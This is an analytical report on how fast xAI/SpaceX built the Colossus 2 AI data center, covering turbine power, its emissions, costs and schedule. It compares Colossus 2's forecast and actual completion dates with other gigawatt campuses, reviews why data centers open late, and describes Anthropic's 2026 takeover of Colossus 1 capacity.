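The plaintiffs' expert calculated that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons in its most recent reporting year. These are potential emissions, which normally assume that a plant runs all year, so the comparison with a measured total exaggerates the gap. For a fairer comparison, the permanent plant's potential emissions are almost 425 tons, from more than twice as much capacity. Dividing by a full year's output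 gives

27 temporary turbines: 1,733 tons ÷ (495 MW × 8,760 hours) = 0.80 pounds per megawatt-hour

41 permanent turbines: 425 tons ÷ (1,200 MW × 8,760 hours) = 0.08 pounds per megawatt-hour.

The temporary turbines could therefore emit about ten times as much for the same electricity. Most of the difference probably comes from the pollution controls. All 14 SMT-130s have SCR, but the other 55 units on the state's list rely on water injection. The state says the SMT-130s can meet the permanent plant's limits, based on the manufacturer's specifications. It didn't order emissions tests until July 2026, almost a year after the first SMT-130s arrived.

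xAI answers that the turbines have not caused violations of air-quality standards and will not. It points to monitoring data and its own experts' modeling, and to the area's official status as meeting federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. Both sides could be right about the facts they cite. An area can stay within the legal standards while a new plant still adds to its residents' risk. What neither the plaintiffs' potential emissions nor the area's official status can show is how much pollution people beside the plant have actually breathed.

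The company told residents it was spending millions of dollars on sound walls, silencers and quieter turbines to reduce noise. Neighbors have filed a proposed class action over the noise, and Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that xAI and SpaceX asked the court to dismiss several of the suit's claims. Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves defends the project more broadly, arguing that xAI's $20 billion investment in the state will create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising for other customers.

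### Cost and reliability compared with the grid

Small turbines waste a lot of fuel. At 36 percent efficiency, a megawatt-hour takes about 9.5 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas, which would cost $38 at an assumed price of $4 per million Btu. A large combined-cycle plant, which uses the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, reaches around 60 percent and would need $23 of gas. The small turbine emits roughly 500 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, compared with roughly 300 for the combined-cycle plant and a recent US grid average of a little under 400. Turbine rental, maintenance and batteries add to the cost of on-site power.

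Even so, the extra cost is small compared with the income from the computers. Running 100,000 chips takes 168 MW of facility power, or about 123,000 megawatt-hours a month. If on-site power cost $100 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, the owner would pay about $12 million more a month. At the rental price that Newkirk and colleagues use, the chips would bring in about $175 million a month. The income from opening one month sooner would therefore cover the extra cost of on-site power for 14 months.

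In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, according to Cleanview's account of SpaceX's stock market filing. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites, so less than two months of that fee would cover the purchase.

Reliability is a better reason to want the grid. A grid has many power plants and can usually lose one without cutting anyone off. An isolated campus depends on its own spares, its batteries and perhaps a single gas pipeline. Training can tolerate short interruptions, but customers using a model notice an outage at once. Colossus 1 is now more robust because it gets most of its power from the grid and the rest from turbines, and uses batteries to handle sudden changes.

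### Can anyone else get turbines this quickly?

On-site power is now common at the largest sites. At least four of the big American campuses compared earlier have on-site generation beyond ordinary backup. Abilene and Prometheus have their own gas plants, and both Colossus sites use turbines. In China, the Galaxy campus draws on its own wind farms. Cleanview credits xAI with inspiring many other developers to generate their own power, so a new buyer faces more competition than xAI did in 2024.

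Newkirk and colleagues assume new turbines take 36 months to deliver, and even xAI has had to wait for some of its permanent units. Existing mobile turbines can be moved within weeks, but the supply is limited. xAI's main rental partner, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, has committed about 1,140 MW to xAI, or 67 percent of its order book, which leaves about 560 MW for everyone else. The Southaven fleet includes four generations of the TM2500, which suggests that xAI took whatever machines it could find.

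The $2 billion purchase is weak evidence that more turbines were available in 2026, because it may have included ones that xAI was already renting. SpaceX has agreed to spend another $925 million on turbines through 2029. The South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility is to supply it with five larger turbines of 380 MW each. Four of those could replace the permanent plant at Southaven, but they are much harder to move than smaller ones.

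The turbines at Southaven may be the best source of quick power over the next year. Units with an expected combined output of about 1.4 GW are due to leave between December 2026 and July 2027, and trailers can carry them to another site. SpaceX could use the ones it owns to restore lost capacity elsewhere if the new site had gas and a permit. Another company would have to persuade SpaceX or a rental firm to sell or lease them.

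SpaceX has also applied to run 35 gas turbines, with a total capacity of about 748 MW, near the Port of Brownsville in Texas, according to the 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026). The application caps nitrogen oxide emissions 1.14 tons below a federal permit threshold, presumably to avoid a longer review. Walton's *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells to Power Planned Starbase* (2026) reports that SpaceX is seeking an air permit for 4 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells for its planned Starbase data center, also in Texas. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, so they emit very little nitrogen oxide. They would also let SpaceX avoid the queue for turbines, if Bloom can make 4 GW of fuel cells in time.

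## Colossus 2: from a warehouse to a gigawatt

Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt of facility power about fifteen months after crews began clearing land. New Carlisle, the fastest of the other big American campuses, took 25 months. xAI again started with an existing building, a warehouse of about a million square feet in the Whitehaven district of Memphis, which Cleanview dates to 2023. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, xAI bought it on March 7, 2025, along with two adjacent sites totaling 100 acres.

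Epoch AI dates the first land clearing, next to the warehouse, to February 28, a week before the purchase. Either xAI had early access or one of the dates is slightly off. The table counts time from February 28. Its facility power figures are IT power multiplied by 1.2 and by 1.4, Epoch AI's two default ratios.

| Date | Months from start | Chips | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
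| Oct 19, 2025 | 7.7 | 110,000 | 239 | 287–335 | Observed |
| Apr 6, 2026 | 13.2 | 220,000 | 490 | 588–686 | Observed |
| Jun 15, 2026 | 15.5 | 440,000 | 946 | 1,135–1,324 | Estimated |
| Late Nov 2026 | 21 | about 580,000 | 1,246 | 1,495–1,744 | Estimated |
| Feb 25, 2027 | 24 | about 720,000 | 1,531 | 1,837–2,143 | Projected |

The first three chip counts come from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended stock market filing from June 2026. The first cluster has about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". The next has 110,000 of the newer GB300 chips and 220 MW, and SpaceX expected a further phase to add at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 MW. The last two counts in the table are rougher because they are based on the assumption that later chips have the same computing capacity as the earlier ones.

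Epoch AI's IT power figures for the first three stages are the filing's figures plus 14 percent for networking and other equipment:

(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946 MW.

The June figure of 946 MW is less certain than it looks. On June 3, SpaceX still described the 400 MW phase as something it expected. Twelve days later, Epoch AI counted the phase as running because the site by then had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough turbines for about 900 MW. Those capacities support a big expansion, but they are 10 and 5 percent below 946 MW.

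### When the site passed a gigawatt

A gigawatt of facility power corresponds to 714 MW of IT power if the ratio of facility to IT power is 1.4, or 833 MW if it is 1.2. Colossus 2 had less than either amount on April 6 and more than both on June 15, so it reached a gigawatt between months 13 and 15.5. If it grew steadily between those dates, it reached a gigawatt between May 10 and May 29. Growth was probably less steady, because chips start up in large groups.

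The April limit is the firmer of the two. Epoch AI expects most of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Even if the April estimate were too low by that factor, and the ratio of facility power to IT power were also 1.4, the site would have had only 960 MW of facility power. If the estimates were instead too high by a factor of 1.4, the site would be short of a gigawatt in June but past it by late November, in month 21, which is four months faster than New Carlisle.

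The power available to Colossus 2's computers alone passed a gigawatt sometime between mid-June and late November. New Carlisle reached the same mark in October, 32 months after its start.

Colossus 2 opened early and then grew quickly. It added 707 MW of IT power in the eight months after its first cluster started, or about 90 MW a month. The other five American campuses added 36 to 55 MW a month. If Colossus 2 had opened just as early but added only 45 MW a month, it would have reached a gigawatt of facility power in about month 19 or 20, still ahead of New Carlisle.

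### What held up each stage

#### The first cluster

Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers outside the warehouse as of August 22, 2025, enough for roughly 200 MW. A post by Musk showed some racks inside by July. The electricity came last. The first turbines reached the power plant site in Southaven on August 1, and an image from September 8 showed them not yet fully connected. By October 19 they looked connected, and the battery installation beside the data center looked complete.

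Ontiveros and colleagues write that xAI built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI fifteen months at Abilene. But their six months end when the chillers were in place, before the computers had enough power. Colossus 2 took 7.7 months to reach a working cluster at 239 MW, and Abilene took 19 months to reach one at 206 MW, so xAI was still more than twice as fast.

SpaceX gives a much shorter time of 91 days for this cluster, which probably covers installing the computers but not the more than four months of preparation before that. Counting back 91 days from October 19 gives a start around July 20, soon after racks began to appear. The count can't have started with the purchase of the warehouse, because it would have ended on June 6, eight weeks before the first turbine arrived.

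#### The second cluster

The next 220 MW of servers needed more cooling. After October, crews began building a large array of air-cooled condensers, rows of big fans that remove heat from the coolant. The array was almost finished in less than three months and was running by April 6.

Power seems to have been the tighter limit at this stage. Mississippi's list of turbines shows 27 at Southaven from early January until late March, with a combined expected output of 505 MW. Both clusters would have needed at least 588 MW at full load. More turbines began arriving in late March, shortly before the date Epoch AI gives for the second cluster.

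SpaceX says it brought this cluster online in 64 days. If that is the installation time, work began around February 1. If the 64 days are counted from when the first cluster came online, the chips were on by late December but couldn't all have run at full power until spring. Either way, the full 490 MW wasn't available until about April, 169 days after the first cluster was running.

#### The next 220,000 chips

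Between late March and early May, xAI brought in 31 turbines, raising the expected output to 1,387 MW. That was enough for 946 MW of IT power, even at a ratio of 1.4 between total power and IT power. Cooling was further behind. On April 6, a second condenser array was about half finished, and crews had just started one for Building 2. By mid-June, the cooling could support slightly less computing than the turbines could, so it was probably the last part to be ready.

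Chip supply doesn't seem to have delayed this stage. SpaceX reports that the chips installed across both Colossus sites had a combined power draw of 1.0 GW on March 31. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 accounts for 340 MW of IT power and the first two clusters at Colossus 2 for 490 MW. The remaining 170 MW may have been chips for the next phase, already in their racks and waiting for power or cooling. This calculation is rough because SpaceX rounds its total and may assume a higher power draw per chip than Epoch AI does.

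Building the shell could affect the schedule more from here on. The first clusters went into buildings that were ready for them, but Building 3 had only half its roof in June.

### The gigawatt of January 2026

On January 17, 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised that it would reach 1.5 GW in April. The next day, Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported the gigawatt claim as fact. On January 19, Epoch AI replied that the site did not have enough cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. According to 3DTested, the site had about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI expected it to reach a gigawatt in May.

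Epoch AI estimated how much computing the site's cooling could support. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, the figure in SpaceX's filing, 350 MW of cooling would support roughly 160,000 to 180,000 chips, depending on how much of the cooling the network equipment needed.

Musk didn't explain how he counted. He most likely counted the 550,000 chips advertised for the site, which would draw 1.1 GW at 2 kilowatts each. He could also have added the two Colossus sites together, as the filing later did. Even more loosely, he could have meant design capacity, since the filing's glossary defines "gigawatt-scale" infrastructure as designed for about a gigawatt or more.

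Colossus 2 was not a working gigawatt cluster in January under any of these readings. Cooling estimates can be off by a factor of two, but doubling 350 MW gives only 700 MW. Turbine capacity is better evidence because it doesn't depend on counting fans. The turbines could produce about 505 MW, and the site had no grid power. Batteries could have added to that for a few hours at most.

SpaceX's own filing supports this. Five months after the announcement, it listed 220,000 chips online at Colossus 2, with another 220,000 to come. If later chips match the earlier ones, the site did not pass 550,000 chips until sometime between mid-June and late November.

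Epoch AI's forecast of May was fairly accurate, although its June estimate can't fully confirm this because it relies partly on SpaceX's figures. In April, the site had at most about 0.7 GW of facility power instead of the promised 1.5 GW. It reached roughly 1.5 GW by late November.

Musk was right that a large cluster was running, and it had been since October. But New Carlisle was probably the first to reach a gigawatt of facility power, in March 2026, about two months before Colossus 2, although SpaceX still claims to have built the first gigawatt-scale training cluster. Colossus 2 has the record for speed because work there began a year later than at New Carlisle.

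### The site in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked Colossus 2 second on November 6, with 946 MW to New Carlisle's 1,037 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, the most of any known site on both measures. The extra 300 MW could have come into use at any time since mid-June and entered the database later.

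Running 1,246 MW of computers at full load takes at least 1,495 MW, but the 58 turbines that remained after xAI removed eleven temporary ones in August had an expected output of 1,429 MW. Some of the permanent turbines may have started since then, or Epoch AI's estimate may be a bit high. The 1,429 MW may also be enough, because computers seldom all run at full load at once.

A grid connection would ease this. Musk posted on November 29 that the site is being connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned power company, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). The 500-kilovolt link is supposed to add almost 1 GW. TVA has given no capacity or date, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW.

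Getting a grid connection has been slow even for xAI. According to Cleanview, the Memphis utility was studying connections of 260 MW to 1.1 GW in May 2025, before xAI had made a final request. Eighteen months later, the connection was still under construction, and Colossus 2 had been running on turbines for over a year.

In early December, Musk predicted that Colossus 2's IT power would double in about 30 days. TMTPost's Chinese news brief *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* calculates that the total would then be about 2.5 GW. Doubling that quickly would require adding more than 40 MW a day, compared with 6.5 MW a day from April to June, the site's fastest measured period.

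The computers would also need about 3 GW of facility power, even at a ratio of 1.2. In early January, the temporary turbines and the whole TVA link would together provide about 2.2 GW. To supply the rest, about two-thirds of the permanent gas plant, which is due in early 2027, would have to be running.

*Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) counts 3.6 GW under construction across SpaceX's sites, so another large expansion soon is believable. A doubling in a month would mean that most of the chips, cooling and power equipment were already in place in early December. In August, Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1,531 MW by late February, once crews had finished Building 3. It thought this would require three more condenser arrays and some mobile coolers.

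### What it cost

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $9.1 billion for the first cluster, $18.6 billion for the site in April and $35.8 billion in June, and projects $58 billion for February 2027. Each figure is about $38 million per megawatt of IT power. At that rate, the site's 1,246 MW would have cost about $47 billion. These estimates are based on a standard rate, not on xAI's accounts.

As a rough check, SpaceX's accounts show that its AI division made capital investments of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a total of $20.4 billion. This is slightly more than Epoch AI's figure of $18.6 billion for Colossus 2 as of early April. But the total also had to cover any work at Colossus 1 and any advance spending on the next phase, so Epoch AI's rate may be somewhat high, unless xAI leased some of the equipment or had yet to pay for it. That rate is unlikely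 to be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports a far lower cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, from an earlier draft of the filing. Morningstar calculates that Anthropic's fee of $1.25 billion a month would repay SpaceX's investment in AI infrastructure in less than a month.

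The figure of $2.7 million per megawatt is plausible only if it leaves out the chips. At that rate, the two clusters would have cost about $1.2 billion, but the AI division invested more than six times as much in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The figure presumably covers the building, cooling and electrical work. The fee would take about 15 months to cover Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of Colossus 2 as of April, not counting fuel, staff and other running costs. The fee also pays for computing at Colossus 1.

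An owner whose chips survive may need to replace only the cheaper part of the data center. If the chips are lost too, they make up most of the rebuilding bill, so saving money on construction hardly reduces it.

### Advantages another builder might lack

xAI had an empty, recently built warehouse large enough for several hundred megawatts of computers. It later added a former logistics warehouse of about 810,000 square feet in Southaven, according to Cleanview. At Abilene, groundwork and the first shell took six months. At Colossus 2, racks were going in by July, about five months after land clearing began. A new building would have delayed them by at least a month, and probably by several, because crews need a roof before they can do much of the work inside.

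Big warehouses are fairly common, but one near a suitable gas supply is harder to find. The small domestic gas line that Cleanview mentions serves the data center in Memphis, not the power plant. At full output, the turbines that were at the plant in May would burn about 300 million cubic feet of gas a day, so they need a major pipeline, which another builder might have to wait for.

xAI also benefited from being near the state line. Opposition to turbines was growing in Memphis, but Mississippi let xAI start without an air permit. Later builders can't count on the same treatment.

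xAI also had its place in the queue for chips. Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that it already had allocations from Nvidia and lacked only the money to pay for them. A company that lost its chips without warning would have no such order waiting, unless it could divert one meant for another site.

Batteries came from Tesla, another of Musk's companies, which sold xAI $430 million worth in 2025. Other builders can buy the same product, though perhaps not as quickly.

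Finally, xAI could spend far more than it earned. In 2025 the AI division had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, some of which came from the social network X. It invested another $12.7 billion that year. In February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, which had a profitable satellite internet business and was about to sell shares to the public. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can afford a project of this size more easily than xAI could, but all have taken longer to build one. Besides money, Colossus 2 needed the building, the gas and the chips to be available at the same time.

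## How predicted completion dates compared with what happened

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five campuses to pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. None did so in the month Epoch AI had forecast. Three had probably passed 1 GW by the end of November 2026, two to four months late, and the other two were still below that level.

| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome or latest estimate | Slip (months) | Delay in the work (months) |
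|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Jan 2026 | Mar 2026 | 2 | 2 |
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2026 | about May 2026 | 3 | 3 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Mar 2026 | Not reached; last buildings opened Jun 2026 | No date | 3 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Jan–Jul 2027 (projected) | 8–14 | about 6 |
| Abilene | Jul 2026 | Nov 2026 (estimated) | 4 | 4 |

The slip is the time between the predicted date and the month the campus reached, or should reach, a gigawatt. The last column excludes the effect of later changes in how Epoch AI estimated each site's power.

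xAI aimed to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt in 12 months, but it took about 15. In February, the month forecast for completion, its turbines in Southaven had a capacity of only about 495 MW.

The delay at Abilene also looks real, and it could be longer than four months. In April 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the last two buildings and moved their expected opening from July to November. Its data from September already gave November 1 as the date, and its automatically generated update log recorded the buildings as progress on that day. So the date may still be a forecast that nobody has checked.

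The estimate that New Carlisle passed a gigawatt only two months late depends on a narrow margin. Its estimated 910 MW of IT power in March comes to 1,092 MW of facility power at Amazon's usual ratio of 1.2. If the true figure was more than 8 percent lower, the campus passed a gigawatt nine months late, in October, when its next two buildings opened. Those buildings were late too, as Epoch AI had predicted in June that they would open that month. Trackers can also disagree by more than this margin. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* points out that Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first to reach 1 GW of IT power, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

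### Two sites whose estimates changed

Epoch AI had called Fairwater Atlanta "borderline" from the start. It estimates that the site's third and fourth buildings opened in June, three months late if the March forecast was for those buildings. But the four buildings total at most about 890 MW of facility power, so the site would have fallen at least about 11 percent short of a gigawatt even if they had opened on time.

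Prometheus is harder to untangle. The forecast still included the five older buildings and the tent that Epoch AI dropped from its count in April 2026. It had believed that the buildings held 129,000 H100 chips, which would need about 155 MW at 1.2 kilowatts each, and a tent has about 26 MW. Adding them back to the 676 MW that Epoch AI projected for the end of November gives

676 + 155 + 26 = 857 MW of IT power,

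which is more than a gigawatt of facility power at any ratio from 1.2 up. Counted the old way, then, Prometheus would have been about six months late. The other two to eight months come from the change in what Epoch AI counts.

Epoch AI has also revised its estimate of past capacity at Prometheus. In June, its data showed the site with about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May. Its current data shows 419,000 for that date and doesn't reach 770,000 until the end of November. Between the two versions, drone video showed that some finished tents had no power. When analysts can't enter a building, the figures they label "observed" may therefore also be forecasts.

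### What share of data centers open on time

Five famous campuses are a small sample, and their owners can pay to build faster. The most quoted wider study is by the data firm Sightline Climate. It tracks 777 data centers of more than 50 MW announced since 2024, which total 190 GW (Utility Dive, 2026).

Sightline found that 26 percent of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, Latitude Media (2026) reports. About 80 opened on time, or at least didn't slip into 2026. The 26 percent figure doesn't measure how late the late projects were. Delays were most common among smaller and newer developers.

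Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 to be completed after that year. About 140 projects totaling at least 16 GW were due, but only 5 GW was under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, and that a typical build takes 12 to 18 months.

These numbers don't fit together very well. If half of the 16 GW is late, the other 8 GW opens on time, and at least 3 GW of that must come from projects that had not visibly started construction by early 2026. Either those projects would have to be built exceptionally fast, or Sightline undercounted the capacity under construction.

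SemiAnalysis thinks the count was far too low. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction for their own use. They also argue that most of the "late" capacity was never going to open in 2026, because it consisted of announcements without financing, grid studies or equipment orders. Over six months, their forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent, and their forecast for leased data centers there changed by less than 5 percent.

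SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, and the forecast could be wrong even though it hasn't changed. But SynMax's satellite study supports the complaint about coverage. It estimated that the US alone added about 11 GW of capacity in 2025, whereas Sightline counted nearly 6 GW worldwide.

SynMax also has the best evidence that builds have become faster. Its median build time fell by five months, and its earliest opening dates show the same gain. A few record builds don't explain the drop, because SynMax left the most extreme cases, including Meta's tents, out of the median. Meta had the fastest project in the study, but across its 11 projects it was slower than the industry average.

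SynMax measured how long construction took, not whether owners met their promised completion dates. A project can be built quickly and still finish late, as happened with Colossus 2, which missed its date despite being the fastest gigawatt build on record.

Whether a project has started matters more to its completion date than how fast its builder usually works. Developers once said they would complete more than 30 GW in 2026, but by April SynMax thought about 10 GW was likely. By that estimate, roughly two-thirds of the announced capacity will be late or never built. This is worse than Sightline's result, even though SynMax is more optimistic about construction.

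### Why data centers open late

#### Power

Getting power causes the longest delays. A quarter of the projects due in 2026 hadn't disclosed how they would get electricity, according to Latitude Media. Quartz (2026) reports waits of up to seven years for new gas turbines.

The Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is the best-documented case. The developers planned two gas plants and applied for a separate air permit for each. The stated emissions for each plant were just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a major source. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which still need gas.

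By then the gas pipeline had permitting problems too. The state land office had refused it a route across public land in March. In May the pipeline company missed a deadline for a historic-preservation approval, and the federal energy regulator opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029. On June 10, Oracle still told investors it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. As of November, Epoch AI projected completion in 2028.

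#### Equipment and weather

In March 2025, the developer DataOne promised to complete its first 50 MW for the cloud company Nebius in New Jersey by September. It used precast walls and prefabricated parts, and the shell went up very quickly. But several suppliers then delivered late, and installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer than building the shell. The first 25 MW was ready around October instead of July. SemiAnalysis estimates that the full 50 MW was ready in January or February 2026, which was still a fast build.

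SemiAnalysis reports waits of three to five years for one type of bushing, an insulated fitting needed to finish a large transformer.

Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner, told investors it would deliver 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025, some of it at Denton, Texas. It later blamed weather and construction problems for delays. Permits and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 had already delayed the work, so it isn't clear how many months of delay the weather caused. Denton had 67 MW at the end of 2025 and 262 MW the following July, according to Epoch AI's September data.

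#### Labor and finance

Evidence of worker shortages is easy to find, but it is hard to show that a shortage delayed a particular opening. According to SemiAnalysis, builders at Abilene paid inflated wages and housed workers on site. The campus was four months late, but there is no public evidence that labor was the reason. Where builders can pay enough to attract crews from across the country, a shortage may raise costs instead of delaying completion.

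Lack of finance tends to stop projects before construction starts. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase planned for early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer, customers and partners. SemiAnalysis has seen no news of it since. Manufacturers of on-site power equipment now commonly ask for 10 to 15 percent up front to hold a place in the queue, which shuts out developers without capital.

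#### Changes of tenant and local opposition

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 MW project with the same developer, Crusoe, according to Epoch AI, so construction may be delayed only slightly. But OpenAI's added capacity now depends on other sites, none of which had opened a building by April 2026.

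Opposition can end a project. In December 2025, developers withdrew plans for a $1 billion data center in Michigan, reportedly for Meta, after months of protest over water, electricity and secrecy. The township then banned new proposals for six months. Such defeats are still rare among large projects. Sightline had counted nine cancellations by early 2026, and SemiAnalysis says most proposals that opponents defeat have no equipment on order. In New Mexico, opposition slowed permits for the well-funded project but didn't stop the project.

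### SpaceX's plan for 2027

SpaceX has made the industry's boldest forecast. In August 2026, Musk said the company "conservatively" aimed to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027, and possibly well over 10 GW. By October he was "highly confident" of 10 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime*. By early November the company's estimate was about 13 GW.

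SpaceX's even larger target of 20 GW is for power and cooling infrastructure by the end of 2027. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* reports that Musk expected about 15 GW of it after delays. SpaceX also expected to have more than 2 GW of computing capacity by the end of 2026. In late November, its two Colossus sites had about 1.6 GW of IT power, or 1.9 to 2.2 GW of facility power, so the company was short of that goal by the first measure but may have met it by the second.

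SemiAnalysis believes the 2027 target is feasible. In November, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 GW under construction at old and new SpaceX sites and identified more than 9 GW in total, including data centers on the company's rocket campuses.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) base their case in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* mostly on construction speed. The structure of MiniHard, a new building at Colossus 2, began to go up in March 2026, and they expected the building to reach 450 to 500 MW in about five months. SemiAnalysis expects a later building, just across the state line in Mississippi, to take four months. At that pace, SpaceX could start a building in mid-2027 and still finish it by December.

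At about $50 billion per gigawatt, the plan would cost $300 billion to $500 billion, which would have to come from customers and suppliers. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to finance some of the chips. It also expects customers to pay $30 billion to $50 billion a year for each gigawatt, because AI companies can earn more than that from the computing capacity. Anthropic and Google can cancel their existing deals with SpaceX at 90 days' notice. That makes it easy for customers to sign, but it leaves SpaceX with the chips and the debt if demand falls.

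There are good reasons to doubt that SpaceX will add 10 GW in a year. It would have to add 833 MW a month, about nine times the rate at Colossus 2, which added about 90 MW a month after it opened.

The five months for MiniHard may also exclude much of the work. MiniHard is probably Epoch AI's Building 3, which had half a roof in June. In August, Epoch AI expected that building to be complete in February 2027, eleven months after its structure began to rise. Epoch AI has since added 300 MW to its estimate for the whole site, so part of the building may have opened before then.

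SemiAnalysis judges other developers by a stricter standard. It considers a project past the riskiest stage once at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a power source and permits are in place. More than 5 GW of the SpaceX capacity it identified was not yet under construction in November. It had found over 9 GW of data center capacity but only over 8 GW of power, and it says SpaceX often settles the power supply after building has begun. This risks leaving buildings empty if the power comes late, as happened with Meta's tents in Ohio.

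Tom's Hardware judged Musk's plan doable "if the stars align". Morgan Stanley's Adam Jonas projects about 8 GW for SpaceX in 2028 and 16 GW by 2030, according to NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*. That would be very fast growth, but a year or more behind Musk's schedule.

### How far to discount an announced date

The five forecasts from November 2025 were for dates two to eight months ahead. The next table compares the wait Epoch AI expected with the actual wait, using the delay in the work and ignoring changes in the power estimates.

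| Campus | Expected wait (months) | Actual wait (months) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Colossus 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 4 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Prometheus | 6 | about 12 | 2.0 |
| Abilene | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| All five | 23 | 41 | 1.8 |

For a large campus already under construction, a reasonable rule of thumb is therefore

likely wait = 1.8 × announced wait.

If an owner promises a gigawatt in six months, eleven months is a better estimate. The New Jersey project fits this pattern closely, although it is much smaller. Its first 25 MW took seven months instead of the promised four, and the full 50 MW took ten or eleven instead of six.

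The multiplier is probably too large for dates more than a year away. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be complete in September 2027, 22 months later. It now expects May 2028, which makes the wait 30 months, or 1.4 times as long. Microsoft has enlarged its plans in the meantime, and the date could slip again. Epoch AI's forecasts were also early by design, since each milestone is the earliest point at which it expects a site to reach the threshold. Companies' own dates may need a larger multiplier. In January 2026, Musk promised 1.5 GW at Colossus 2 in three months, and it took about ten months.

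Applying the rule to SpaceX's plan turns the 14 months from early November 2026 to the end of 2027 into 25 months, so the 10 GW would arrive around December 2028. The rule should not be used for parts of the plan where construction has not started. For announced projects in general, SynMax's figures suggest that only about a third of the capacity can be expected by the promised year.

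## What happened when computing capacity was lost or changed hands

An owner that loses a data center can get some computing capacity back before rebuilding by moving the work to existing computers. In 2026 Anthropic took over more than 300 MW of working computers within weeks of signing a contract. Doing the same with a gigawatt would be much harder, because hardly anyone has that much to spare.

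### Two handovers in 2026

Anthropic ran short of computing capacity early in 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). On May 6, SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, announced a deal with Anthropic in *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the deal covers all the capacity at Colossus 1, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips to be available "within the month".

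The exact day of first use isn't public. Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits on the day of the announcement, but it credited several recent computing deals for the increase. SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), describes capacity increasing through May and June at a reduced fee. The agreements also cover Colossus 2, which Anthropic was to use from June. By June 15, Epoch AI listed Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which has 340 MW of IT power. The handover therefore probably took no more than six weeks, although the listing doesn't prove that every chip was in use. At the pace of the five large campuses compared earlier, building another 340 MW would take six to nine months.

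SpaceX could give up Colossus 1 because it had just built the larger Colossus 2, where it was already training its next model, Grok 5. IT power at Colossus 2 roughly doubled in April and again by mid-June. Anthropic already had software to run its Claude models on Nvidia chips, as well as on Amazon's and Google's. It also wanted the capacity for serving subscribers, and that work is easier to move than a large training run.

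Anthropic's other deals show how long a customer may wait for capacity that isn't already running. Google and the chip designer Broadcom agreed to provide Anthropic with 5 GW, but the first of that capacity arrives in 2027.

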